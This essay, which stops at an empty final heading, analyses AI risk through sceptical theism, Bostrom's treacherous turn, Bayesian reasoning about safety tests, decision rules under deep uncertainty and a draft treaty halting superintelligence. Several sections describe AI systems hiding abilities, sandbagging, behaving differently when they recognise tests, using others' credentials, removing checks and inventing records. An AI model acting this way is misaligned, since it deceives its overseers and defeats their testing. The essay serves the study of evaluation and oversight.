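The philosopher William Rowe imagined a fawn that is terribly burned in a distant forest fire and lies in pain for days before it dies. We can see no good that its suffering made possible, however hard we try, so Rowe concluded that there probably is none. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow suffering that served no greater good, so Rowe took the fawn as evidence that no such God exists.

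Philosophers known as sceptical theists reply that God would know of many goods that we don't, and that we have no reason to think the ones we know are a representative sample. So even if God had a reason, they would not expect to see it. Rowe's step from "we see no reason" to "there is no reason" is called the "noseeum" inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* traces the name to insects of the American Midwest that are so small that campers never seem to find them in the tent, even when they know the insects are there.

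Critics think this reply leads to unacceptable conclusions. Suppose a sceptical theist finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. For all she knows, the child's suffering is necessary for some greater good, so she seems to have no reason to call an ambulance. Sceptical theists deny that this follows from their view, and Danaher does not say who is right.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom doubts that testing a superintelligent AI in a closed environment would show that it was safe to release, even if it behaved well in every one of many realistic situations. He argues that a clever enough unfriendly AI would realise that good behaviour was its best way to get released. It would then reveal its aims only when people could no longer stop it, which he calls the treacherous turn.

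The AI might also fail some of the harder tests on purpose so that its abilities alarmed nobody. Programmers could look for signs of this in its inner workings, but Bostrom thinks it might expect them to and disguise its planning as something harmless. It might even accept being shut down if it predicted that its makers would then build a successor with similar aims. Bostrom allows that there could be a brief moment when the AI has thought of deceiving people but has not yet hidden the thought.

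Danaher argues that Bostrom and the sceptical theists make the same move. Their opponents infer how things are from how they seem. Both answer that the agent in question is far more intelligent than we are and may have purposes we cannot see, so appearances are a poor guide. Danaher admits three differences:

- God is supposed to be as intelligent and powerful as anything could be, while a superintelligence would only be far more intelligent and powerful than people.
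- God is supposed to have made everything, so everything we experience is some evidence of what God wants. An AI did not make the world, and its testers see only what it does in front of them.
- Sceptical theists warn against trusting apparent evil, and Bostrom warns against trusting apparent goodness.

He also grants that belief in God affects nearly everything else a person believes, whereas doubts about AI affect only how people deal with AI. But he thinks the consequences there could still be serious, and that they point in opposite directions.

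### Two opposite conclusions

One possible response is a reductio ad absurdum, which rejects an idea because it has absurd consequences. If a clever enough AI could hide its intelligence, then Google's self-driving car might already be doing so, as might IBM's Watson, the program that beat two human champions on a television quiz show in 2011. Danaher compares this suspicion to the philosopher David Hume's point that no number of past sunrises can prove that the Sun will rise tomorrow. Hume was right, but it is reasonable to ignore his point in everyday life. Engineers have also done well so far by testing their machines and expecting them to go on behaving the same way. On this view, Bostrom should give up or revise the idea of the treacherous turn, and developers should continue with careful testing. They could still worry about deceptive AI, but not about every deception that is merely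 possible.

The other possibility is an argument a fortiori, meaning "with even greater force". Bostrom's scenarios may sound absurd only because we are used to thinking about what people could do, and a superintelligence could choose from a much wider range of plans. If so, even Bostrom isn't worried enough, and people should stop all AI research and development and hope that no existing system has already begun to deceive them. Pointing out the benefits of AI would not help, because nobody could tell whether something that seemed beneficial now would turn out well in the long run. Danaher thinks this argument is more persuasive about AI than about God, since testers have only an artificial environment to judge from, not the whole of creation.

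He does not choose between the two conclusions. He thinks participants in the debate first need to agree on how plausible a scenario must be before it counts as a reason to act.

Both conclusions seem too strong. Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction, so it gives no reason to trust one less than another. Bostrom gives a specific reason for doubt, which is that the system may gain something by passing the test. A restaurant that expects an inspector on Tuesday has a reason to scrub the kitchen on Monday night, and someone can be less impressed by the clean kitchen for that reason without doubting induction in general. But there is little reason for suspicion if the system could not put on an act, and Watson gave no sign of knowing that anyone was testing it. The a fortiori argument is wrong in the opposite direction, because the possibility of deception does not make every test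 worthless.

### Wykstra's condition

In 1984 the sceptical theist Stephen Wykstra proposed a rule that avoids both extremes. The rule is that "I see none" supports "there is none" only if you would probably see one if it were there. *Foundations of Skeptical Theism* (Wykstra and Perrine, 2012) gives the example of a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, looks at it carefully, sees no viruses and prepares to use it. He would have seen no viruses whether or not there were any. He could, however, reasonably conclude from a careful look that there was no syringe on his desk.

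Justin McBrayer objected in *Cornea and Inductive Evidence* (2009) that Wykstra's rule is too strict. Suppose a man learns that a million people have tickets in a lottery he has entered, and concludes that he will lose. If he were going to win, everything would still look the same to him. The rule therefore seems to imply that he has no good evidence that he will lose.

Wykstra and Perrine reply that the rule is about probabilities. In McBrayer's example, the man at first has no idea whether there is one ticket or a million. Suppose he thinks these equally likely. He is certain to win if there is one ticket, and has a one-in-a-million chance if there are a million. So if he learned only that he was going to win, he should be almost certain that his was the only ticket. News of a million tickets is therefore very unlikely if he is going to win, which makes it strong evidence that he will lose.

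On their reading, for seeing nothing to be strong evidence of absence, the chance of seeing nothing when the thing is there must at least be below 50%. They define strong evidence as enough to move someone from undecided to firm belief, for example from 50% to 99%. By Bayes' rule, a search that never gives false alarms can do that only if it misses the thing, when it is there, at most about 1% of the time.

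### What a clean test is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI has a certain dangerous ability, and that a test for the ability never gives a false alarm. If *d* is the chance that the test would detect the ability in an AI that has it, then after one clean result:

P(dangerous) = 0.1 × (1 − *d*) / (0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9)

For example, if 100 of 1,000 such systems have the ability, a test that detects it 90% of the time misses 10 of them, while all 900 harmless systems pass. So 10 of the 910 systems that pass are dangerous, or about 1.1%. If the test detects the ability only 20% of the time, it misses 80, and 80 of the 980 systems that pass are dangerous, or about 8.2%. The weaker test fails Wykstra's condition, and a clean result from it only slightly lowers the initial 10% chance that a system is dangerous.

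Repeating a weak test helps if each run has an independent chance of detecting the ability. If a test detects it 20% of the time, ten runs will all miss it in about 11% of dangerous systems (0.8^10). That is almost as good as one run of the 90% test, which misses 10%.

But a test may also miss an ability for a reason that is the same on every attempt. Suppose there is an even chance that the method cannot detect the ability at all, for example because it never puts the AI in a situation where the ability would be useful. Out of 100 dangerous systems, 50 will pass however often the testers repeat the test. If a method that can detect the ability does so 90% of the time, the chance that a system is dangerous falls to 5.8% after one clean result and 5.3% after two. Further clean results can never lower it below 50/950, or about 5.3%.

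A second method could lower the figure further if it was blind to different things:

| Clean results | Dangerous systems that pass, out of 100 | Chance that a system that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 10% |
| One test that detects the ability 20% of the time | 80 | 8.2% |
| Ten independent tests of that kind | 11 | 1.2% |
| One test that detects the ability 90% of the time | 10 | 1.1% |
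| One method with an even chance of being blind, repeated for ever | 50 | 5.3% |
| Two such methods with unrelated blind spots | 25 | 2.7% |
| Three such methods with unrelated blind spots | 12.5 | 1.4% |

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes such a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that deliberately try to make a model fail. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the audits found models that had used credentials belonging to others, removed checks in their way, and invented records without telling the user. The three approaches probably share some blind spots, so multiplying their separate chances of failure would understate the chance that all three fail together. They also do little to reveal an ability that nobody thought to look for.

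These calculations also require an estimate of the detection rate. Researchers can get one by giving some systems a hidden ability and counting how often testers who don't know about it find it. If the testers find it in 18 of 20 systems, the rate is roughly 90%. This is a good way to compare testing methods, but researchers can plant only abilities they already know about, and an AI that developed an ability by itself might hide it better.

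### A system that tries to pass

A test is less likely to detect an ability in a system that tries to hide it. Suppose a test would detect a dangerous ability 90% of the time in systems that made no effort to hide it, but half of all dangerous systems would recognise the test and hide the ability successfully. The test then detects the ability in only 45% of dangerous systems. If the same systems recognise the test and hide the ability every time, repeating the test will not catch them.

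A clean result can slightly raise the probability that a system is dangerous. If 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous and always pass the test, while 5% of the 900 harmless ones fail by mistake, then 100 dangerous and 855 harmless systems pass. The chance that a system that passed is dangerous is about 10.5%, up from 10% before the test.

### Models that recognise tests

When Danaher wrote in 2015, nobody had seen an AI recognise that it was in a safety test, but by 2025 several groups of researchers had. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its aims and often identified their exact purpose.

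*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of ordinary use. The models rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

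Li and colleagues measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they would do so unprompted or behave differently as a result. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. But there is separate evidence that recognition affects behaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that it has already influenced the results of some safety tests. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten mostly older models followed rules more often when told that someone might be monitoring them. The average difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across the models.

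A small experiment from November 2026 comes closest to what Bostrom described. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in an environment where they could cheat by taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

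If the runs were independent, ten of them would have about a 98% chance of catching a model that cheats in 34% of runs, but only about a 52% chance of catching one that cheats in 7%. Ten clean runs would therefore lower an initial 10% suspicion that a model cheats at the higher rate to about 0.2%, but would lower the same suspicion about the lower rate only to about 5%. The experiment took a couple of days and compared the models in a single environment, and its author calls it very tentative.

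Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Many attempts seem to have failed because the model misjudged the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they realised that they were supposed to respect the warning, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen say that the test matched real use only approximately.

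### What the findings do to Danaher's two conclusions

These results count against the reductio. It seemed absurd to suspect Watson of hiding anything, but some current models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. It is therefore reasonable to discount their good results without also doubting that the sun will rise tomorrow.

The results support the a fortiori argument much less, because it needs deception that people could not detect or allow for. In these studies, researchers found the differences by comparing tests with real use or by changing one sentence in the instructions. A model can also recognise a test without having hostile aims, and one that does worse when it recognises a test is either not trying to seem safe or doing so badly.

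Still, if a system hid its abilities perfectly, no study would report it, so by Wykstra's condition the lack of such reports is poor evidence that no system does this. Comparing tests with real use doesn't solve the problem, because it exposes only systems that behave differently in the two. An AI that was waiting to act until nobody could stop it would behave well in both. Good behaviour in real use would be strong evidence of safety only if a hostile AI would probably have acted by then.

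Other methods may be harder to fool. Li and colleagues report that Nguyen and colleagues could tell from a network's internal activity, rather than its output, whether it had recognised a test. Outsiders can also check how well a company's tests work. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce agreed to spend six weeks at OpenAI checking the company's tests of deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

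Planners have good reason to take the treacherous turn seriously when deciding how much to trust a test, but the evidence does not make all testing useless. Clean results on today's models are most informative when they come from different methods with measured detection rates. Nobody can measure those rates on a superintelligence in advance, and rates from weaker systems may be too high. Suppose a planner starts with a 10% probability that an AI has a dangerous ability, and thinks there is an even chance that every available method would miss it. Passed tests cannot lower that probability below about 5.3%, however many there are. Danaher suggests that a 5% or 10% risk of human extinction may be enough to take seriously, though an infinitesimal one isn't. But the 5.3% is the chance that the AI has the ability, and the chance that it would use it to kill everyone is lower.

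## How to choose when the possible attacks cannot be listed

Analysts of deep uncertainty think a planner can act sensibly without knowing how an attack would happen. A family can keep three months' wages in the bank without guessing whether the boiler will break, the car will break down or someone will lose a job. In the same way, a planner can compare options by how badly each would turn out if something unforeseen went wrong.

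The planner has to decide how much weight to give the possibility of an attack he has never thought of, and different rules for setting that weight can lead to different choices.

### Three options and an unforeseen threat

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a new AI run its electricity grid. It can hand over the whole grid at once, start with one town and extend the arrangement if all goes well, or keep the AI out. As far as its experts can tell, the AI would do the job well. But the AI might also be hostile and able to do harm in a way that nobody has imagined. The payoffs here are invented:

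| Option | If the experts' model holds | If an unforeseen threat appears |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1000 |
| Proceed in stages | 70 | −120 |
| Refrain | 0 | −50 |

If the threat appears, staging loses much less than proceeding, because the government would see trouble in the first town in time to save the rest of the grid. Refraining still loses 50, since a hostile AI might attack from outside.

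### Expected value with a catch-all

The standard rule is to multiply each payoff by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. To cover threats he hasn't listed, the planner adds a single catch-all hypothesis. If the government gives the unforeseen threat a 5% probability, proceeding is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1000 = 45. Staging is worth 60.5 and refraining is worth −2.5, so the government should proceed in stages.

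But surprises can also be good. Suppose that in half of the unforeseen cases the AI turns out to be twice as useful as expected, worth 200 if the government proceeds and 140 if it stages. The average payoff in an unforeseen case is then −400 for proceeding, 10 for staging and −25 for refraining. With the same 5% probability of an unforeseen case, proceeding is worth 75 and staging 67. So the planner needs to estimate the average payoff of each option when a surprise occurs, as well as how likely a surprise is.

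This rule can still recommend caution. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, discuss a policy-maker considering cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. She might prefer to go ahead in every case she can describe, and still decide against it because she fears the cases she can't. Her decision is consistent with maximising expected value if she includes the catch-all in the sum.

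### Rules that need no probabilities

A planner who has no idea how likely the threat is can use a rule that ignores probabilities. Under maximin, he looks only at the worst payoff of each option and picks the option whose worst payoff is least bad. Under minimax regret, he works out how much worse each option would do than the best option in the same circumstances, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest:

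| Option | Worst payoff | Regret if the model holds | Regret if the threat appears | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −1000 | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Proceed in stages | −120 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Refrain | −50 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A government refrains under maximin but proceeds in stages under minimax regret. The philosopher Rush Stewart (2025) classifies both rules as precautionary.

Maximin comes from game theory, where it suits a player whose opponent gains whatever he loses, so it fits a hostile agent better than it fits the weather. But an AI that only wanted the government's electricity would have no reason to make the government's losses as large as possible. Maximin also ranks options only by their worst cases, so the government would still have to refrain if the gain from proceeding were a million instead of 100. And if a planner can't list every outcome, he may have to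 accept that extinction is conceivable whatever he does, in which case maximin gives him no reason to prefer one option to another.

A choice made by minimax regret can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose an insurer offers the government an expensive insurance policy, with a payoff of −400 if the model holds and −10 if the threat appears. The policy's largest regret is 500, so the government turns it down. But −10 is the best payoff available if the threat appears, which raises staging's largest regret to 110. Refraining's is still 100, so under minimax regret the government should switch from staging to refraining because of an offer it rejected.

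### A rule between expected value and maximin

Another rule combines the experts' model with the worst case:

value of an option = (1 − ε) × expected value on the known model + ε × worst case

The number ε (epsilon), between 0 and 1, measures how much the planner distrusts the model. At 0 he follows the model, and at 1 he follows maximin. One justification is that he trusts the model's probabilities with weight 1 − ε and has no idea how to distribute the rest. He makes the most pessimistic assumption, which puts all the remaining weight on each option's worst outcome, and chooses the option that then does best.

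In the example, the three options are worth:

- Proceed: 100 − 1100ε
- Proceed in stages: 70 − 190ε
- Refrain: −50ε

Proceeding is better than staging when 910ε is less than 30, which means ε is below about 3.3%. Staging is better than refraining when 140ε is less than 70, which means ε is below 50%. An official who puts ε at 5% and a colleague who puts it at 40% disagree widely about the danger, but both should vote for staging.

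### When the stages give no warning

Staging does so well only because the government expects a warning from the first town. An AI capable of a treacherous turn would run the grid perfectly in that town and attack only once it controlled the rest. Staging then also risks a loss of 1000, and its value falls to 70 − 1070ε. This is less than the value of proceeding for every ε below 1, so staging is never the best choice. Refraining is better than proceeding when 1050ε is more than 100, which means when ε is above about 9.5%. Minimax regret now favours refraining too.

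The government may think that the stages would give a warning in some cases and not in others. If it treats ε as an ordinary probability that the threat appears, it can average staging's two possible losses:

| Chance that the stages give a warning | Average payoff of staging if the threat appears | Values of ε for which staging is best |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −120 | 3.3% to 50% |
| 75% | −340 | 4.3% to 19.4% |
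| 50% | −560 | 6.4% to 12.1% |
| 25% | −780 | None |
| 0% | −1000 | None |

With these payoffs, staging is worth considering only if the chance of a warning is more than about a third. The officials would probably learn more by arguing about that chance than by trying to agree on ε.

### Robust decision making

The main idea of robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND, is to look for the assumptions that would make a plan fail. Analysts run a plan through a computer model many times, with a different combination of assumptions each time. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with it, and run the new plan through the model again. They want a plan that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

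The analysts found that a southern California water agency's existing plan did badly mainly when rainfall declined, climate change reduced imported supplies, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could prepare for that combination without agreeing on how likely it was.

Steele and Stefánsson mention versions of the method that sort hundreds to millions of scenarios into a few groups that people can think about. But all these scenarios come from the same model. If the model doesn't allow an AI to imitate an engineer's voice on the telephone, no number of runs will produce an attack that uses an imitated voice. Steele and Stefánsson interpret the method as aiming to cover the possibilities broadly enough that later discoveries only fill in details. It can fail if a discovery falls outside the possibilities it covers.

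One way to cover more attacks is to describe scenarios by their effects. There are far fewer kinds of power outage than ways to cause one. "The grid is down for a month" covers sabotage by any method, including those nobody has thought of, and a hospital with its own generator and enough fuel is protected against all of them. Ragusa's quarantine worked in a similar way against a disease that nobody understood.

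The problem remains because the list of effects may be incomplete too. The AI might leave the grid running and use the grid's control network to reach something more valuable. A hostile agent might also study the government's plan and choose the effect the government had prepared for least.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known policy for dangers that nobody fully understands. In a weaker version, the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed only that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under the stronger World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations adopted in 1982, activities should not proceed when their potential harms are not fully understood. The Rio version would permit all three options for the grid, while a strict reading of the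 Charter would allow only refraining.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when strong precaution makes sense. Borrowing from John Rawls, he recommended maximin when a planner has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet with AI, because someone who hopes that AI will cure cancer cares a great deal about what they would give up by choosing restraint.

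*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that this principle matches our intuitions in the central cases, and argues that several different precautionary practices from navigation match them better. *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin, 2013) interprets the principle more modestly, as a rule of thumb for people who know that they may face unpleasant surprises and can't calculate the best response.

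Gardiner also required the feared outcome to be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that everyone who works on the principle seems to agree on this. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version that requires a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which the activity could lead to catastrophe. An attack that nobody has thought of can't meet that condition if the mechanism has to be the attack itself. But the planner can describe a more general mechanism, in which an AI with the wrong aims searches for weaknesses and finds one. Researchers have already seen AI agents find weaknesses that their testers missed, so this mechanism seems plausible enough to count. It is uncertain whether the search would find anything catastrophic.

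### Discovering a new possibility

These rules treat the catch-all as fixed, but planners keep discovering possibilities missing from their lists. Economists say that someone who has not thought of a possibility is "unaware" of it, which is different from giving it a probability of zero. Someone who gave an attack zero probability would bet everything she owned against it, but someone unaware of it would have no opinion to bet on.

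Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a theory of how beliefs should change after someone discovers a new possibility. When someone uses Bayes' rule to eliminate a possibility, its probability passes to the remaining ones in proportion to what they already had. Karni and Vierø's theory reverses this, so the old possibilities give up probability to the new one in proportion to what they had, and their odds relative to one another stay the same.

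Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, gives the example of drawing balls from an urn. Someone thinks the next ball has a 1/2 chance of being red, a 1/4 chance of being blue and a 1/4 chance of being some new colour. She then draws a green ball. She might now give red 1/2, blue 1/4, green 1/16 and any further new colour 3/16. Green's probability comes entirely from the 1/4 she had given to new colours, and red is still twice as likely as blue.

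Schipper points out that many other sets of numbers would keep red twice as likely as blue, so the theory doesn't determine how much probability green should get. It is also unclear why she should trust her old odds after learning that the list behind them was incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson argue that she should keep the odds between two old possibilities only if the discovery has no bearing on which is more likely.

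Suppose a planner thinks an AI is twice as likely to get into the control room by hacking the door as by deceiving a guard. He then discovers that it can imitate his voice. This gives the AI a new method of attack, but it also makes the guard easier to deceive, so the planner should change the old odds. Discoveries about a hostile agent will often require such changes, because one new skill can improve many of its plans.

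### "None of the above"

Karni and Vierø's 2013 theory assumed that people never expect further discoveries. Their *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014) dropped this assumption and added an outcome called "none of the above", with its own probability and value. A person's choices can reveal that value. Karni and Vierø imagine a patient choosing between an established medicine and a new one that did better in trials but might have undiscovered side effects.

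Suppose success is worth 100 to the patient and failure is worth 0. The old medicine works 70% of the time, so it is worth 70. The new one has a 5% chance of an unknown side effect and otherwise works 80% of the time, so it is worth 0.95 × 80 = 76, plus 5% of the value he gives the unknown side effect. If he takes the old medicine, he must value that side effect at −120 or less.

Karni and Vierø interpret this value as the patient's attitude to the unknown, which may be fear or excitement. Steele and Stefánsson think it can also be based on evidence. A policy-maker may expect the unforeseen effects of a major new technology to be bad because such effects have often been bad before. When a government decides for millions of people, evidence is a much better basis for this value than a minister's feelings.

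A discovery can make people think there is either less or more left to find. Karni and Vierø give examples of both. When people explored the Earth, each new region they found left fewer to discover, but finding atoms or the structure of DNA opened up new fields. The surprises in the attack on Hugging Face seem closer to the second kind, because the investigators were looking for one sort of misbehaviour and found several others.

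Some philosophers doubt that the catch-all makes sense, because nobody can picture every way the world might be and then subtract the ones on the list. Steele and Stefánsson accept this objection to a catch-all that covers everything, but they defend a more limited one that stands for possibilities the planner suspects he has missed and might be able to describe later. Their version fits a clever hack better than it fits strong cognitive uncontainability, where the planner may never be able to describe what he missed.

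### Where the catch-all's probability could come from

A planner can try to estimate the probability of a surprise from how often surprises have happened before. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next observation would be of an unrecorded kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a security team has recorded 400 attacks, and 20 of them were one of a kind, the chance that the next attack is of a new kind is about 20/400, or 5%.

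This works if the next attack comes from the same sort of attacker as the last 400 did. A more capable agent would be a new sort of attacker, and it could deliberately avoid every method on record.

Steele and Stefánsson suggest expecting surprises in new or complicated situations, because such situations have often brought them before. They mention the early industrialists, who did not know that their factories would change the climate, and the engineers who first linked computers in the late 1960s, when few people foresaw pocket-sized computers connected to most human knowledge. But a planner's estimate of how likely a surprise is depends on which kinds of surprise the planner counts. Many technologies have done some harm that nobody foresaw. None has killed everyone, but a planner could never count such a case, because nobody would survive it.

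Grant and Quiggin add that people can learn about their own blind spots by observing other people's. If Cotra, who studies AI professionally, can be wrong about five aspects of one incident, an official who reads about AI in their spare time should expect to miss at least as much. That is a good reason to give the catch-all some probability, but it doesn't determine how much.

Planners could also ask an AI to lengthen the list. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, warned that organisations were already using language models to make decisions under uncertainty, with little evidence that the models were good at it. AI has improved a great deal since then, but that creates a new difficulty, because a hostile AI would have a reason to leave its own plan off the list.

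The probability the planner gives the catch-all should match the probability he expects, on average, to give it later. Steele and Stefánsson call this principle Awareness Reflection. Suppose he gives the catch-all 5%, but thinks a year of research is equally likely to lower that to 2% or raise it to 12%. The average is 7%, so he should give it 7% now. The principle doesn't apply if he expects something to damage his judgement in the meantime, such as a mind-altering drug or, presumably, persuasion by the AI.

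None of these methods gives a precise figure, but the government may not need one. In the example, if the government can rely on a warning, any figure between 3.3% and 50% leads to the same choice. If the stages give no warning, it only has to decide whether the figure is above or below 9.5%. That is still hard, because many people's estimates of the danger from AI are so close to 9.5% that a small change in the estimate would reverse the decision.

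### Pascal's mugging

A thought experiment invented by Yudkowsky and later retold by Bostrom shows how a tiny probability can determine a decision. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

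The same thing can happen with the catch-all. If the loss from proceeding with the grid were a billion instead of 1000, and staging still gave a warning, proceeding would be best only if the threat's probability were below about one in 33 million. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unknown attack that precisely. The mixed rule is especially easy to exploit because anyone who can imagine a worse disaster can change the result without offering evidence.

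Planners can respond by ignoring any probability below some limit, and Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic has roughly this effect. But small risks add up, so someone who ignored every risk of one in 10,000, and took 10,000 independent ones, would have about a 63% chance of suffering at least one disaster. It therefore makes more sense to apply the limit to a policy's total risk than to each risk separately.

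Another response is to limit how large a loss the planner counts. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to eight expected deaths, which is serious but would not outweigh everything else a government does. The limit helps less if the planner also counts people who might live in the future, since there could be vastly more of them.

The comparison to Pascal's mugging doesn't fit most of the debate about AI well. Pascal has no reason to believe the mugger, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for thinking that disaster is likely. Their reasons may be bad, but the size of the predicted harm doesn't show that. The objection works much better against someone who concedes that the probability of disaster is negligible but still thinks the possibility should decide the matter.

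### The unforeseen costs of restraint

Restraint can also cause harm that nobody foresaw. A country that keeps AI out of its laboratories might later face a disease that AI would have cured. If refraining from the grid project also carried a probability ε of an unforeseen loss of 1000, refraining would be worth −1000ε and proceeding would still be worth 100 − 1100ε. Proceeding would be better for every ε below 1. A possible catastrophe gives no reason for restraint if restraint is just as likely to lead to one.

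Surprises can count against the familiar option. Steele and Stefánsson note that when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought importing coal was a reasonable alternative. Coal was the usual fuel in Europe, but it turned out to have an enormous downside that the decision-makers knew nothing about. New methods can also work as intended. In the 1920s Australians released a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and it did so without becoming a pest itself, though some of Australia's other attempts to control pests with imported animals ended badly.

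Someone who wants to be more cautious about AI than about doing without it therefore needs a reason to expect worse surprises from AI. One possible reason is that a hostile AI would look for ways to do harm, unlike a disease that we fail to cure. Another is that a government that holds off this year can usually proceed next year, but may not be able to take back a grid that an AI has seized. Both arguments are reasonable, but the second is weaker if a rival country won't wait, or if people die in the meantime.

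### Paralysis

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks a strong precautionary principle is incoherent because it forbids every option, including inaction. Regulating a new drug may keep it from patients who need it, and not regulating it may poison them. Nobody can rule out serious harm from either choice. In his view, people fail to notice this problem only because they focus on some dangers and overlook others.

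The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that a version of the precautionary principle must not forbid the same precaution it recommends. If it does, the planner has to change the kind of harm that triggers the principle, or the amount of evidence it requires, until it permits at least one precaution. If it permits several, the planner should prefer the less costly ones.

The rule "Avoid anything that might lead to disaster in some unforeseen way" fails Steel's test, because refraining from the grid project might also lead to such a disaster. "Avoid giving any system control that you could not take back" passes, as long as refraining doesn't give that kind of control to somebody else's AI. This second rule also permits starting with one town, provided the government keeps the old control room staffed and is sure it could switch back.

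## Courses of action and what each assumes

The surest way to avoid giving a more capable agent irreversible control is never to create it or attract its attention. Governments that cannot or will not do this could let AI advance gradually, prepare for emergencies, threaten rivals who rush ahead, or try to ensure that an AI benefits from peace. Each of these courses depends on different beliefs about an agent that nobody has met.

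### A halt to superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban, and researchers at MIRI have drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence until someone works out how to build it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

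The draft mainly limits training, measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Any training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
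| Running more than 16 top AI chips together (about $500,000 worth in 2025) | Only in a monitored facility |

These limits are low enough that the ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable. An H100, the Nvidia chip the draft uses as its unit, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them at half their top speed would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, so anyone cheating would need years or many more chips. Inspectors could track new chips because Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them, and only ASML builds the machines TSMC uses.

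Better training methods could make these limits ineffective. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year, a system that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^24 in a little over four years. The draft therefore restricts some research too. Those restrictions are much harder to check, because inspectors can count chips but can't detect a new method that a researcher has only memorized. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses that problem, using the MIRI draft as its example, but leaves open which research to prohibit.

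A halt to AI development requires fewer assumptions about the agent's abilities than any other way of dealing with AI. Its supporters don't need to know how a superintelligence would win, only that it might, and that nobody could build one without a lot of specialised hardware. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, which is why they set low limits on it. They also list the drawbacks: the world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the arrangement might help authoritarian governments. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks.

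The obvious difficulty with a halt is that governments don't want one. Scher and colleagues concede this, and estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years. MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a near miss, and that governments could start with modest steps. The United States and China might first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. However, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against smaller steps that leave AI research running for now, because the danger might not become much clearer before it is too late.

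The draft allows members to put pressure on countries that refuse to join, through sanctions and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence. A halt could therefore lead to war if a powerful country stayed out and the members had overestimated its willingness to back down.

### Staying quiet in space

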